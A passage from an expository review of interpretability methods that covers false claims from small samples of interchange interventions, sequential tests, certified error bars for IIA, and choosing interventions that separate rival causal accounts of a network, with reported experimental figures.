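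Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on how much detail we use to describe them. Sorting a list upward and sorting it downward are different procedures, but both fit the description "sort the list, then check it". Sun and Toneva therefore define equivalence relative to a chosen level of detail, and show that definitions without one don't work.

### False claims from small samples

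Researchers often estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and accept a claim if the highest estimate is above the threshold. He and colleagues tested this on the GPT-2 models, using a fixed set of 2,048 prompt pairs for which they knew every true rate. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the best group's true rate, so the claim that some group exceeded it was false. The estimates still supported the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

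Sampling error alone can cause this. If a group's true rate is 89.5%, it will score above 90% on 100 random prompts about 39% of the time. Choosing the best of many candidates can make the problem worse. In parity networks with 42 candidate groups and 32 swaps for each, choosing the best group this way led to false claims being accepted at least 87% of the time. Measuring the chosen group again on new pairs removes the selection bias but not the sampling error.

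He and colleagues propose a procedure that adds up evidence after each swap and stops only when the evidence is strong enough. On the ten Pythia runs, it accepted false claims in 0.1% of simulated tests. They also used it on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing, they wrote down each claim and how many swaps they expected it to need. They established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps each.

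Showing that a group of heads is enough takes far fewer swaps than showing that no smaller group is. On a task about capital cities, it took 100 swaps to show that three heads were enough in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but 114,148 to show that no pair was. Comparing algorithms has a similar imbalance, because one successful alignment can support a candidate algorithm, but a failed swap counts only against the alignment tested.

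### Error bars for IIA

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated way of choosing swaps, then calculates error bars for it. If the number of swaps n is fixed in advance, an estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ when

$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, estimating the score to within 5 percentage points requires 738 swaps, and estimating it to within 1 point requires about 18,400. These counts no longer apply if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

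A simple version of these intervals needs many swaps. A better version uses the fact that scores vary little when nearly every swap succeeds, which usually reduced the number needed by a factor of 10 to 30. In one case, Asiaee took a network trained on handwritten digits, removed half of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer, and tested the smaller network as an explanation of the original. Establishing an IIA of at least 90% took 64 swaps with the better intervals and 1,141 with the simple ones.

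That result used mild swaps, in which each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image. The estimated IIA was 99%. When the chance was 50%, the same explanation scored only 69%. This difference is far larger than the sampling error, so an IIA means little unless we know how the researcher chose the swaps.

Error bars also can't show whether the alignment is right. Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating a quantity and identifying the causal structure. The map that made a carry change Llama's answers by absurd amounts passed nearly every swap, and a more precise score would not have shown whether the carry was real.

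### Choosing swaps on which the candidates disagree

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) automate the choice of interventions that separate rival accounts of a network. At each step, their method finds the intervention that uses the fewest resources among those for which the remaining accounts' predictions differ. It tries that intervention on the network and discards every account that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no intervention within a resource limit can separate the remaining accounts. If the original list included the true account, every remaining account correctly predicts the network's response to all interventions within that limit, including untried ones.

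The researchers tested this on images of three colored digits. The first digit determines which of the other two matters, and the network has to classify that digit as 5 or more, or less than 5. In the original images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could use either shape or color. Standard image networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones. But when the researchers edited one digit, the networks' answers differed from those given by the shape rule 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to use color.

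These two rules agree only on the original images, so changing a digit's color is enough to tell them apart without access to the network's internals. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to determine how a network would respond to every permitted edit. The guarantee held in all 1,728 runs where the true account was among the candidates.

The method is less reliable when every candidate is wrong in the same way. The researchers built three networks with an internal unit that appeared to carry the first digit but had no effect, because the network got that digit by another route. In every candidate the unit mattered, and all the candidates predicted the same result from changing it, so the method had no basis for testing that change. With a high cost limit, 97% of the runs that allowed changes to this unit ended in a false guarantee.

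Adding 20 random swaps exposed 69% of these false guarantees. So it makes sense to choose most swaps to separate the candidates and a few at random. If 5% of all possible swaps would contradict every remaining candidate, about 60 random swaps give a 95% chance of finding a contradiction.
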